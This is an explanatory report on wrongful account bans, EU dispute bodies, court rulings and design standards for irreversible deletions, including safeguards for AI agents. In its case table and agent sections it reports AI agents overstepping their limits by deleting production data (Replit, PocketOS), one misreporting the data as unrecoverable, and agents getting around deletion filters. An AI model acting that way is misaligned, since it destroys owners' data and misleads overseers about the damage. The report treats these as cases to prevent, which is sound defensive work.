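A user can take a platform's decision to any dispute body that a national regulator has certified. Article 21 doesn't seem to require the user to complain to the platform first. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses owes the platform nothing unless they clearly acted in bad faith. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the body's decision does not bind the platform.

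Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, is based in Dublin and handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It began with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. It had received more than 30,000 complaints since November 2024, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) has the newest detailed figures, covering April 2025 to March 2026.

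| | All disputes | Account suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Received | More than 24,000 | More than 14,000 |
| Within its scope | 12,400 | More than 5,000 |
| Decided after seeing the content | 2,907 | Fewer than 150 |
| Share of those overturned | 59% | 35% |
| Default decisions for the user | 7,378 | Roughly 5,000 |

The last number is estimated by subtracting the default decisions about posts from the total. The centre's largest category was disputes in which users wanted an account back, which made up 44% of the disputes within its scope.

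When the centre accepts a dispute about an account, it asks the platform for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. The centre does this without finding that the ban was wrong, and the platform can leave the account closed. Default decisions made up 72% of the total. Counting them as reversals would give a misleading overturn rate of 88%.

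Meta received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts and supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them, or about 2%. Platforms sometimes tell the centre that they can't find the content, or send something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. Some platforms argue that Article 21 doesn't cover bans for repeated violations, but the centre rejects this argument.

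The most worrying claim is that the content can't be found. Under Article 17, a platform that bans someone over a post must be able to explain, on the day of the ban, what was wrong with the post. If it can't find the post a few months later, either its search is poor or it has deleted the evidence. If it has deleted the evidence, no reviewer can check the decision.

The process can work when the platform cooperates. In March 2025, a Romanian user disputed a TikTok ban for hate speech. TikTok sent the centre the post in May. The centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok reported that it had carried out the decision. In another case, the centre upheld TikTok's ban of a Dutch user who had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment.

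#### Who can't use it

The centre does not take disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material. That excludes many of the people with the most compelling complaints, including people like Rodney, whose accounts hackers had used, and Madison Archer, the Australian beautician banned over a video with her daughter. Suspected abuse images should not be sent to a private dispute body, for good reason, but the centre could check whether a hacked user had received an answer, or whether a copyright owner had withdrawn a complaint, without seeing any. Other certified bodies may accept these cases, since each has its own scope.

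Hanson's case could have qualified, because the centre accepts disputes about fraud. The centre took 65 days on average to decide, so a dispute filed right after Meta's refusal might have ended around early June, before The New York Times published her story on 21 July. But she would have received only a default decision unless Meta had sent the evidence.

#### Do platforms comply?

The centre still doesn't get consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions. The best evidence comes from disputes that three civil society groups brought over hateful posts that platforms had left up. The centre sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on these disputes but knew of only "a handful" that they had implemented. Platforms may be more willing to restore an account than to remove a post, but there are no comparable figures for accounts.

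Article 24 requires platforms to publish the share of dispute decisions they implement. If they published this share separately for accounts and for default decisions, users could judge whether going to a dispute body was worth two months of their time.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

People who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, so the 35% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of all account bans that are wrong.

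Suppose a platform bans a million accounts, and 50,000 of the bans, or 5%, are mistakes. One in five innocent users appeals, but only one in a hundred violators does. That produces 10,000 justified appeals and 9,500 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would overturn

10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 9,500) ≈ 51%.

If one in ten violators appealed instead, there would be 95,000 unjustified appeals, and the same perfect reviewer would overturn only 9.5% of all appeals, even though the platform's error rate is 5% in both cases.

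A second problem with the centre's account figures is that the platform also influences which cases the centre can review. A platform might send the content mainly when it expects to win, which would make 35% too low for the disputes as a whole. Or it might send whatever is easiest to find, which could make the figure too high or too low. If the centre saw the content in 150 of 5,000 eligible disputes and overturned 52 of those bans, the share of mistaken bans among all 5,000 could be anywhere from 1% to 98%.

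Users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to eucrim, a European law journal. Dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases in the same period and overturned 52% of those they resolved. The blogging site Tumblr approved 42% of its users' appeals in the second half of 2025, or 47% excluding duplicates, according to its owner Automattic. These figures show that complaining, which is free, is often worthwhile. However, they combine decisions about posts and accounts, so they don't show how often either kind is wrong.

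Platforms remove hundreds of millions of pieces of content in Europe every year, and MyJoyOnline rightly calls the centre's report "only a snapshot". To measure the error rate of all bans, independent reviewers would have to check a random sample, including bans nobody appealed.

### Does an appeal stop the purge?

Articles 17 to 24 don't require a platform to keep a banned user's photos, messages or contacts while an appeal is pending. This is a serious omission because appeals can take a long time. A user who complains on the last day of the six-month complaint period and then goes to a dispute body could wait about 270 days from the ban, or 360 in a highly complex dispute, plus the time the platform takes to answer the complaint. By comparison, Google Cloud's deletion timetable ends after about 180 days. The dispute body Appeals Centre Europe accepts only bans from the last six months,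 so a user who waits that long to complain may miss its deadline.

Article 30 requires online marketplaces to keep traders' names, addresses and payment details for six months after the contract ends, so that others can bring claims against those traders. This preserves some of the information a buyer would need for a claim against a banned seller, but the seller's own appeal has no protection from early deletion.

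A user could argue that the Digital Services Act already implies a duty to preserve a banned account's data while an appeal is possible. Article 20 requires platforms to offer an "effective" complaint system for at least six months and to reverse mistakes promptly. A platform that erases an account after 30 days can't properly reverse its decision in the fifth month. This argument seems sound, but a court would have to accept it. It is safer for the user to ask the platform to restrict its use of the data under Article 18 of the GDPR, preferably on the day of the ban.

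### What courts have ordered

A user can sue at any stage without first complaining or going to a dispute body. Article 54 also lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Act. Consumers can usually sue in the country where they live. The Act doesn't set court fees. The EU has a simplified procedure for cross-border claims worth up to €5,000 that doesn't require a lawyer, but it suits claims for money better than urgent requests to stop a deletion.

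Several of the best-known European rulings predate the Act and rest largely on contract law. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook's terms did not entitle it to delete the users' posts and block their accounts, and ordered it to restore the posts. Facebook had to commit to telling users before it blocked their accounts, giving the reason, and letting them respond before it made a new decision. This protects users more than Article 17 of the Act, which lets a platform give its explanation at the same time as the ban.

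In December 2019, a court in Rome ordered Facebook to reactivate the page of CasaPound, an Italian neo-fascist movement, and set a penalty of €800 for each day of delay. Facebook had closed the page three months earlier. This was an interim order, and in 2022 the Rome court decided the full case in Facebook's favour. Interim orders are still the most useful kind for someone whose account is about to be permanently deleted, because they can preserve the account until the case is decided.

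In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that X had breached the DSA by failing to give Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, a proper statement of reasons for making his account harder to find. His account had stayed open, so the ruling is better authority on the duty to explain restrictions than on restoring banned accounts.

In March 2021 a court in Bologna heard the case of a user whose profile and linked pages Facebook had removed without explanation. The court could not restore the account because Facebook had permanently deleted the data, so it awarded him €14,000.

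## What the cases have in common, and design standards for irreversible actions

The triggers in the main cases range from a photo taken for a doctor to a field left blank in a setup tool, but the owners needed much the same things afterwards.

| Case | Trigger | Who or what decided | Notice | Time to loss | Data or money survived? | What reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, Meta, 2026 | Alleged fraud | Unknown | Named a rule but no post | Unknown | Yes | Meta, after a newspaper asked |
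| Rodney, Meta, 2025 | Hackers broke the rules | Software, according to the notice | Accusation only | Soon after suspicious logins | Yes, at least her group's account | Meta, after a newspaper asked |
| Ault, Meta, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | "Doesn't follow our rules" | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing so far |
| Mark, Google, 2021 | Photo for a doctor | Classifier, then probably reviewers | List of possible reasons | Two days | Google announced permanent deletion | Nothing |
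| Buttfield-Addison, Apple, 2025 | Failed gift card code | Unknown | No reason | Soon after the failed code | Yes | Apple, after press coverage |
| Khane, Microsoft, 2026 | Hacker changed his security details | Unknown | Email calling the suspension irreversible | Unknown | Yes | Microsoft, after a viral post |
| Boudih, AWS, 2025 | Failed identity check, perhaps a client's unpaid bill | Unknown | Five days, by email | Days | Nearly all | AWS, after a blog post |
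| UniSuper, Google Cloud, 2024 | Blank field in a setup tool | Software | None | One year | Yes, in separate backups | UniSuper and Google |
| Railway, Google Cloud, 2026 | Unknown | Software | None, according to Railway | Unknown | Yes | Google, in about 20 minutes |
| SaaStr, Replit, 2025 | Empty query results | AI agent | None | Immediate | Yes | The customer, with a rollback |
| PocketOS, Railway, 2026 | Credential error in a test system | AI agent | None | Nine seconds | Yes | Railway |
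| Cardholders, Bank of America, 2020 | Reports of stolen benefits | Fraud filter | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Regulators, nearly two years later |
| Lobstar Wilde, 2026 | Request for about $300 | AI agent | None | One transfer | No, the recipient sold the tokens | Nothing |
| Facebook user in Bologna, ruling in 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | No explanation | Unknown | No | Nothing, but a court awarded €14,000 |

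In ten of the fourteen cases, the data or money, or a copy of it, still existed when someone with authority looked for it. For most account holders, the hard part was getting that person to look. In Railway's case, by contrast, the reversal was quick but the recovery was slow.

Microsoft, AWS and Replit's agent also each told a customer that data was gone or beyond recovery when it wasn't. In six of the fourteen cases, nobody outside the company knows whether a person or software made the decision.

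### What the sample leaves out

Five of the recoveries followed press coverage or a widely read post. But publicity did not help Mark, and the UniSuper and SaaStr recoveries did not depend on it. The sample also exaggerates the role of the press, because reporters have little reason to cover a user who wins an ordinary appeal. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users have won tens of millions of complaints to platforms, nearly all without publicity.

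The table makes deletions by AI agents look easier to repair than they are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of the cases where the reports made clear whether the harm could be repaired, 40% were unrecoverable and another 29% took the user substantial effort to repair. These reports aren't a random sample either, since most came from a site where developers report faults. But they include many cases where people lost files on their own computers, where no hosting company keeps a spare copy.

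### Standards for closing an account

A company should treat blocking an account and erasing it as two decisions and give them to separate systems. The software that looks for fraud or abuse could block an account immediately but would have no technical means of erasing it. A false positive could then lock the owner out for days, but it could not destroy the data without a second decision.

The purge should wait until appeals are over. One rule would set the purge date at the end of the appeal period or 30 days after the latest decision, whichever is later. Suppose a platform bans a user on 1 March and allows six months for appeals. If the user appeals in August and the platform refuses on 20 October, the earliest purge date is 19 November. If the user then goes to an outside dispute body, the purge waits for that decision too. The appeal period should start only when the company has sent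 notice through at least two channels, because an email like the one AWS sent Abdelkader Boudih is easy to miss.

Owners should be able to download their data during a ban, after proving who they are. The company can withhold flagged files and release contacts, calendars and everything else it has no reason to suspect. An export makes a wrongful purge much less damaging, although it doesn't restore an email address or a phone number.

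Companies should also tell owners truthfully whether their data still exists. A status page that reads from the storage system could show whether the data is intact, hidden but recoverable, or purged, and the date of the next change. The page would fit well in the portal that Skeadas and colleagues propose, where banned users can follow their appeals. Support staff and chatbots could check it before answering, and if the page is down, they should say they don't know.

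Each appeal needs one person who is responsible for it until it ends. That person must be able to see the evidence, stop the purge and reverse the ban. The user needs a reference that leads back to the same person, but not the reviewer's real name, since disclosing it could expose staff to harassment. None of the nine agents who dealt with Boudih seems to have had this role.

If the company can't decide in time, it should restore the account provisionally, as Regulation E makes US banks credit disputed payments during a long investigation. After ten business days, an email provider could let a suspended owner read old messages and receive new ones, but not send any. Mark could then have received the security codes he needed for his other accounts. Meta could similarly offer the read-only access that its Oversight Board suggested as a temporary penalty. Provisional access would be wrong where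 reading alone could hurt someone, for example if the account contained a stalking victim's address.

### What EFF and the Santa Clara Principles ask for

Digital rights groups made some of these demands years ago. In April 2020, platforms were relying more on automation because the pandemic had disrupted human moderation. In *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*, York and McSherry (2020) wrote for EFF that platforms should promise to restore human review after the crisis. They also noted that Twitter was issuing only temporary suspensions for the time being, and that YouTube would issue strikes on videos only when it had high confidence in a violation.

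The platforms kept the automation, and in July 2026 EFF acknowledged that it had become "a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech online". Platforms remove so many accounts that calling for automation itself to be temporary now looks unrealistic. Twitter's precaution of making the automated decision temporary is more practical, because a company can do that however much it automates.

In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) make eight recommendations on automated moderation. They want users to be able to explain the context of a post, human moderators to decide appeals promptly, and companies to audit their systems for bias, especially in languages with little training data. EFF cites a leaked document which reported that Meta's terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, though EFF doesn't explain what the 77% is a share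 of. None of the eight recommendations covers what happens to an account's contents while an appeal is pending.

The Santa Clara Principles, which a group of human rights organisations and academics published in 2018 and expanded in 2021, ask companies to identify the offending content and to send the notice in a form that users can still open after losing the account. A person who took no part in the first decision and who knows the language and culture involved must review the appeal. Users should be able to submit new information, track the appeal and receive reasons for the result. Companies should also publish how many appeals succeed and how many accounts they restore without an appeal.

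Camille Hanson's notice didn't identify a post, so it would have failed the first of these tests. Apple, Facebook and Google had all endorsed the principles by the time of the second version, which suggests that endorsement alone changes little. The principles also allow automated suspensions only when a company has "sufficiently high confidence" in the process. The accurate detector in the made-up example would probably meet that condition, yet 9.5% of its bans were mistakes. The principles don't require companies to preserve an account until the appeal ends, so a company could follow every rule on notice and review and still be unable to restore the account of a user who wins.

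### What a six-month delay costs

Holding data costs money, and a rough calculation shows when it is worth it. Suppose a company deletes a million accounts, each with 50 GB of data, and keeps the data for another six months in slow storage at $0.004 per GB a month. The storage costs

1,000,000 × 50 × $0.004 × 6 = $1.2 million.

If 1% of the deletions are mistakes and each costs the owner $500, the wrongful losses come to

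10,000 × $500 = $5 million.

The delay is worthwhile if appeals rescue at least 24% (1.2 ÷ 5) of the wrongly closed accounts. Only accounts that the company would otherwise have purged before answering the appeal count towards the 24%, because the delay makes no difference to the rest.

That may be hard to achieve. If only one in five innocent users appealed, even a perfect reviewer would rescue only 20% of them, and the delay would cost more than it saved. Clear notice and an easy appeal therefore help make the storage worth paying for.

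A company can also keep the data for less time when nobody appeals. Suppose it holds every account for one month, and holds the 5% under appeal for five more. The first month costs $200,000 and the next five cost $50,000 in total, so the delay is worth its cost if appeals rescue 5% of the wrongly closed accounts. Paying $10 for a person to review each of the 50,000 appeals would raise the break-even rate to 15%, still below the 20% in the pessimistic case. But owners who don't learn of the ban within a month get no benefit.

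| Assumptions | Cost of delay | Wrongful loss | Share that appeals must rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1.2 million | $5 million | 24% |
| Each mistake costs the owner $2,000 | $1.2 million | $20 million | 6% |
| Only 0.1% of deletions are mistakes | $1.2 million | $0.5 million | The delay never pays |
| Faster storage at $0.02 per GB a month | $6 million | $5 million | The delay never pays |
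| One month for all, six for the 5% who appeal | $0.25 million | $5 million | 5% |

These numbers are all illustrative. The $500 is the hardest to defend because a family's only photos have no market price. The 50 GB estimate is probably too high for most banned accounts, since many are fake and nearly empty.

The larger problem is that the company bears the $1.2 million cost of delay, while its users bear the $5 million cost of purging early. A company that considers only its own costs will therefore purge early even when the delay is clearly worthwhile overall. A duty to preserve data during appeals would make platforms pay for the delay, as provisional credit does with banks.

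### Standards for AI agents

An agent can delete a database in seconds, long before anyone could appeal, so safeguards have to act before the command runs or delay it. Governments have begun to publish guidance on this. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), a US cybersecurity agency, announced joint recommendations with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which contains the recommendations, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, updated its own framework in June.

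#### Narrow credentials

An agent should hold only the permissions its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that high-impact actions should require "just-in-time" credentials, which a system issues when the agent needs them. PocketOS's token, by contrast, worked for everything in the account.

Written instructions are a poor substitute for blocking dangerous actions in the system. Agents failed to follow the user's instructions in 56 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In some cases, the software had shortened a long session to save space and dropped the instruction from the agent's working text, which a model that follows instructions more reliably wouldn't fix. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends blocking a dangerous tool in the system over asking the agent not to use it.

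#### Confirmation the agent can't give

Confirmation should come from a person, through a channel the agent can't access, as Jer Crane of PocketOS proposed. The Australian Signals Directorate says system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and gives deleting critical records as an example. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default if nobody is available to approve it.

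The check works best at the company that stores the data. Software on the user's computer can block a particular deletion command, but Zhong and colleagues found that agents get around such filters by deleting the file another way. The storage company receives the request to delete a volume however the agent words it. Its message to the owner could list what the deletion would destroy and the date of the newest independent copy. Crane would have seen that the deletion would destroy a live database and that the newest independent copy was three months old.

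#### Separate backups and dry runs

At least one backup should be out of reach of the credentials that can delete the original. Such copies saved UniSuper's systems and William Baude's lecture notes. A business should also practise restoring its backup, since taking a week to restore it may be too slow.

Destructive commands should by default only list what they would delete, and the deletion itself should require a separate command. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggested that online services offer such previews so that users can approve an agent's changes before they become final. A preview must list everything that would be deleted, so one for PocketOS would have had to include the backups as well as the volume. Forms should also default to keeping data. The blank field in UniSuper's setup should have meant "keep until someone decides otherwise".

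#### A long enough period for undo

If a deletion goes ahead anyway, the system should hide the data for a while before erasing it. A week would be a better default than Railway's 48 hours, because it covers a long weekend and gives customers time to notice the problem. The same protection should apply when an agent empties a database without deleting the disk. Customers who need immediate erasure, for example after storing a secret by mistake, could waive the wait with a second person's approval.

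Transfers on a blockchain have no such period, so an agent like Lobstar Wilde needs a payment limit instead.

### How far undo for agents has come

In 2024, Patil and colleagues built GoEx, one of the early undo systems for language model agents. They argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so a user should be able to let the agent act and then reverse the action. GoEx offers two kinds of undo. In one, the model writes a second command to reverse the first and tests the pair on a small copy. In the other, the system holds a database change open until the user accepts it, which guarantees that the user can cancel the change but makes other users wait.

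For online services, GoEx keeps a list of reversals that have worked, so that a model should be wrong about each kind of action at most once. Because a single mistaken deletion can be permanent, GoEx also limits the damage by giving the agent credentials only for the services named in the user's request. Patil and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can really undo a sent email.

Later systems plan for recovery in more detail. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, from 2025, which prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. It also describes STRATUS, where a separate undo agent records the other agents' actions. Before an agent acts, POLAR itself looks for a way to recover from the action, and rejects the action if it can't find a good enough one. The tested version, however, didn't simulate the full result of an action.

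*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines snapshots of the agent's local files and programs with compensating actions that undo changes to outside services. For instance, the system saves the old values before changing a database. In system and database administration tasks, this added only 1% to 3% to the time the agent needed. But the system records only supported requests that pass through its own intermediary. It might have missed a command that an agent sent straight to Railway, and it could not have reversed the deletion unless Railway offered a way to undo it.

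For files, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which keeps an agent's changes in a holding area until the user accepts them. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 ordinary tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and interrupted the user less. This is the most convincing of these results for everyday use because YoloFS protects files even when the agent doesn't notice the damage. However, a hurried user can still accept a bad change, and YoloFS can't take back a password the agent has already leaked.

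Restoring an earlier state can cause new mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which rolling an agent back led to a double payment. The rollback returned the agent to a point before the payment, but the money had already been sent. A record of completed payments that the rollback doesn't change would prevent this.

Waghmare and Sufi, who rank actions in five classes by how far people can reverse them, also found that one database tool made each change final before reporting back, so a later command to cancel it had no effect. They could reverse the change if they had saved the old values first and nobody had since edited the same row. Their rules let an agent treat a change as restorable from a saved copy only if the system confirms that copy before the agent acts.

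Classifying actions as reversible or irreversible is also uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list rates 115 of 536 agent tools as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a selection with AI help, the new ratings matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools, and most of the other new ratings were stricter. A company would learn more from deleting test data and trying to recover it than from such a list.

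Research on undoing agents' actions is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory over time, found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback and even fewer could undo effects outside the agent's own system.

### Objections to delay and human approval

#### Abuse

Criminals would gain little by appealing just to delay deletion, because under these standards the account stays blocked while its data is preserved. They could still overwhelm reviewers by creating accounts in bulk and appealing every ban. The exception Skeadas and colleagues make for mass-created accounts would solve most of this problem, provided an innocent new user can still ask for a review.

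The objection is stronger against exports and provisional access. A hacker who convinces the company that he is the owner could download the victim's photos, and the attacks through Meta's support chatbot show that identity checks can fail. If an account's password or email address changed shortly before the ban, the company should withhold both exports and provisional access until it has established who the owner is. This would delay help for some real owners, including people in Khane's position, but it wouldn't put their data at risk.

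#### Duties to erase

Privacy rules on retention and erasure do not require a company to delete a user's data in the middle of a dispute. Companies must not keep personal data longer than necessary, and the GDPR gives people a right to have it erased. But the GDPR makes an exception for data that someone needs for a legal claim, and Article 18 lets users ask a company to store data instead of deleting it. The company should still set an end date for storage, restrict staff access and use the data only for the appeal.

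When the owner asks for deletion, the objection largely holds. Someone leaving an abusive partner may want an account deleted immediately, and six months of compulsory storage would be a burden. A short pause is still reasonable, because the request could come from a hijacker or an AI agent. After the pause, the company should erase the data. Other people have interests too, so if an account contains intimate pictures that the owner posted without the subject's consent, the company should preserve what the police or the appeal requires and delete the rest.

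#### Illegal material

A company can't hand back child sexual abuse material or keep it indefinitely for the user's convenience. It can move the flagged file to a restricted system, follow the law on reporting and preserving it, and hold the rest of the account under the ordinary rule. The objection holds for immediate exports, because the company may have missed other illegal files. It could release the contacts and calendar first, and the pictures only after a review or a police clearance like the one Mark obtained.

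#### Approval fatigue

People who see too many approval requests stop reading them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to agents. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task.

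The number of requests is a serious objection to asking for approval of everything. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of 1,209 harmless agent runs, their safeguard would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, someone who starts 50 tasks a day would get nearly 80 requests.

Companies can cut the number of approval requests by letting agents work freely where mistakes are easy to undo. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that requests fell by 84% when Claude Code was confined to a restricted area of the computer and its commands there were approved automatically. Files inside that area are still unprotected, so they need backups or a system like YoloFS. The remaining requests should be short and show whether the user can reverse the action, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. *Task-State Governance* proposes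 a similar warning for the undo button, listing the steps it can't reverse.

When an agent's job consists of irreversible actions, such as sending hundreds of emails, nobody will read hundreds of approval requests carefully, so limits on volume and recipients are likely to work better than approvals. IMDA also suggests measuring how often people reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since very few rejections or very fast responses may mean that they have stopped checking. A platform could use the same two measures on the staff who decide its appeals.

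#### Cost

For some companies that hold a lot of data and make few mistakes, delaying every account deletion by six months would cost more in storage than it saved. The shorter schedule avoids much of that cost. A small forum may not be able to afford a reviewer for each appeal, but it can give its members a download link before it deletes anything, at almost no cost.

Reviewers cost more than storage. In the example with one month for everyone, reviewers account for $500,000 of the $750,000 total. A company that is short of money should therefore cut human review of brand-new, empty accounts before it shortens the time it keeps old accounts.
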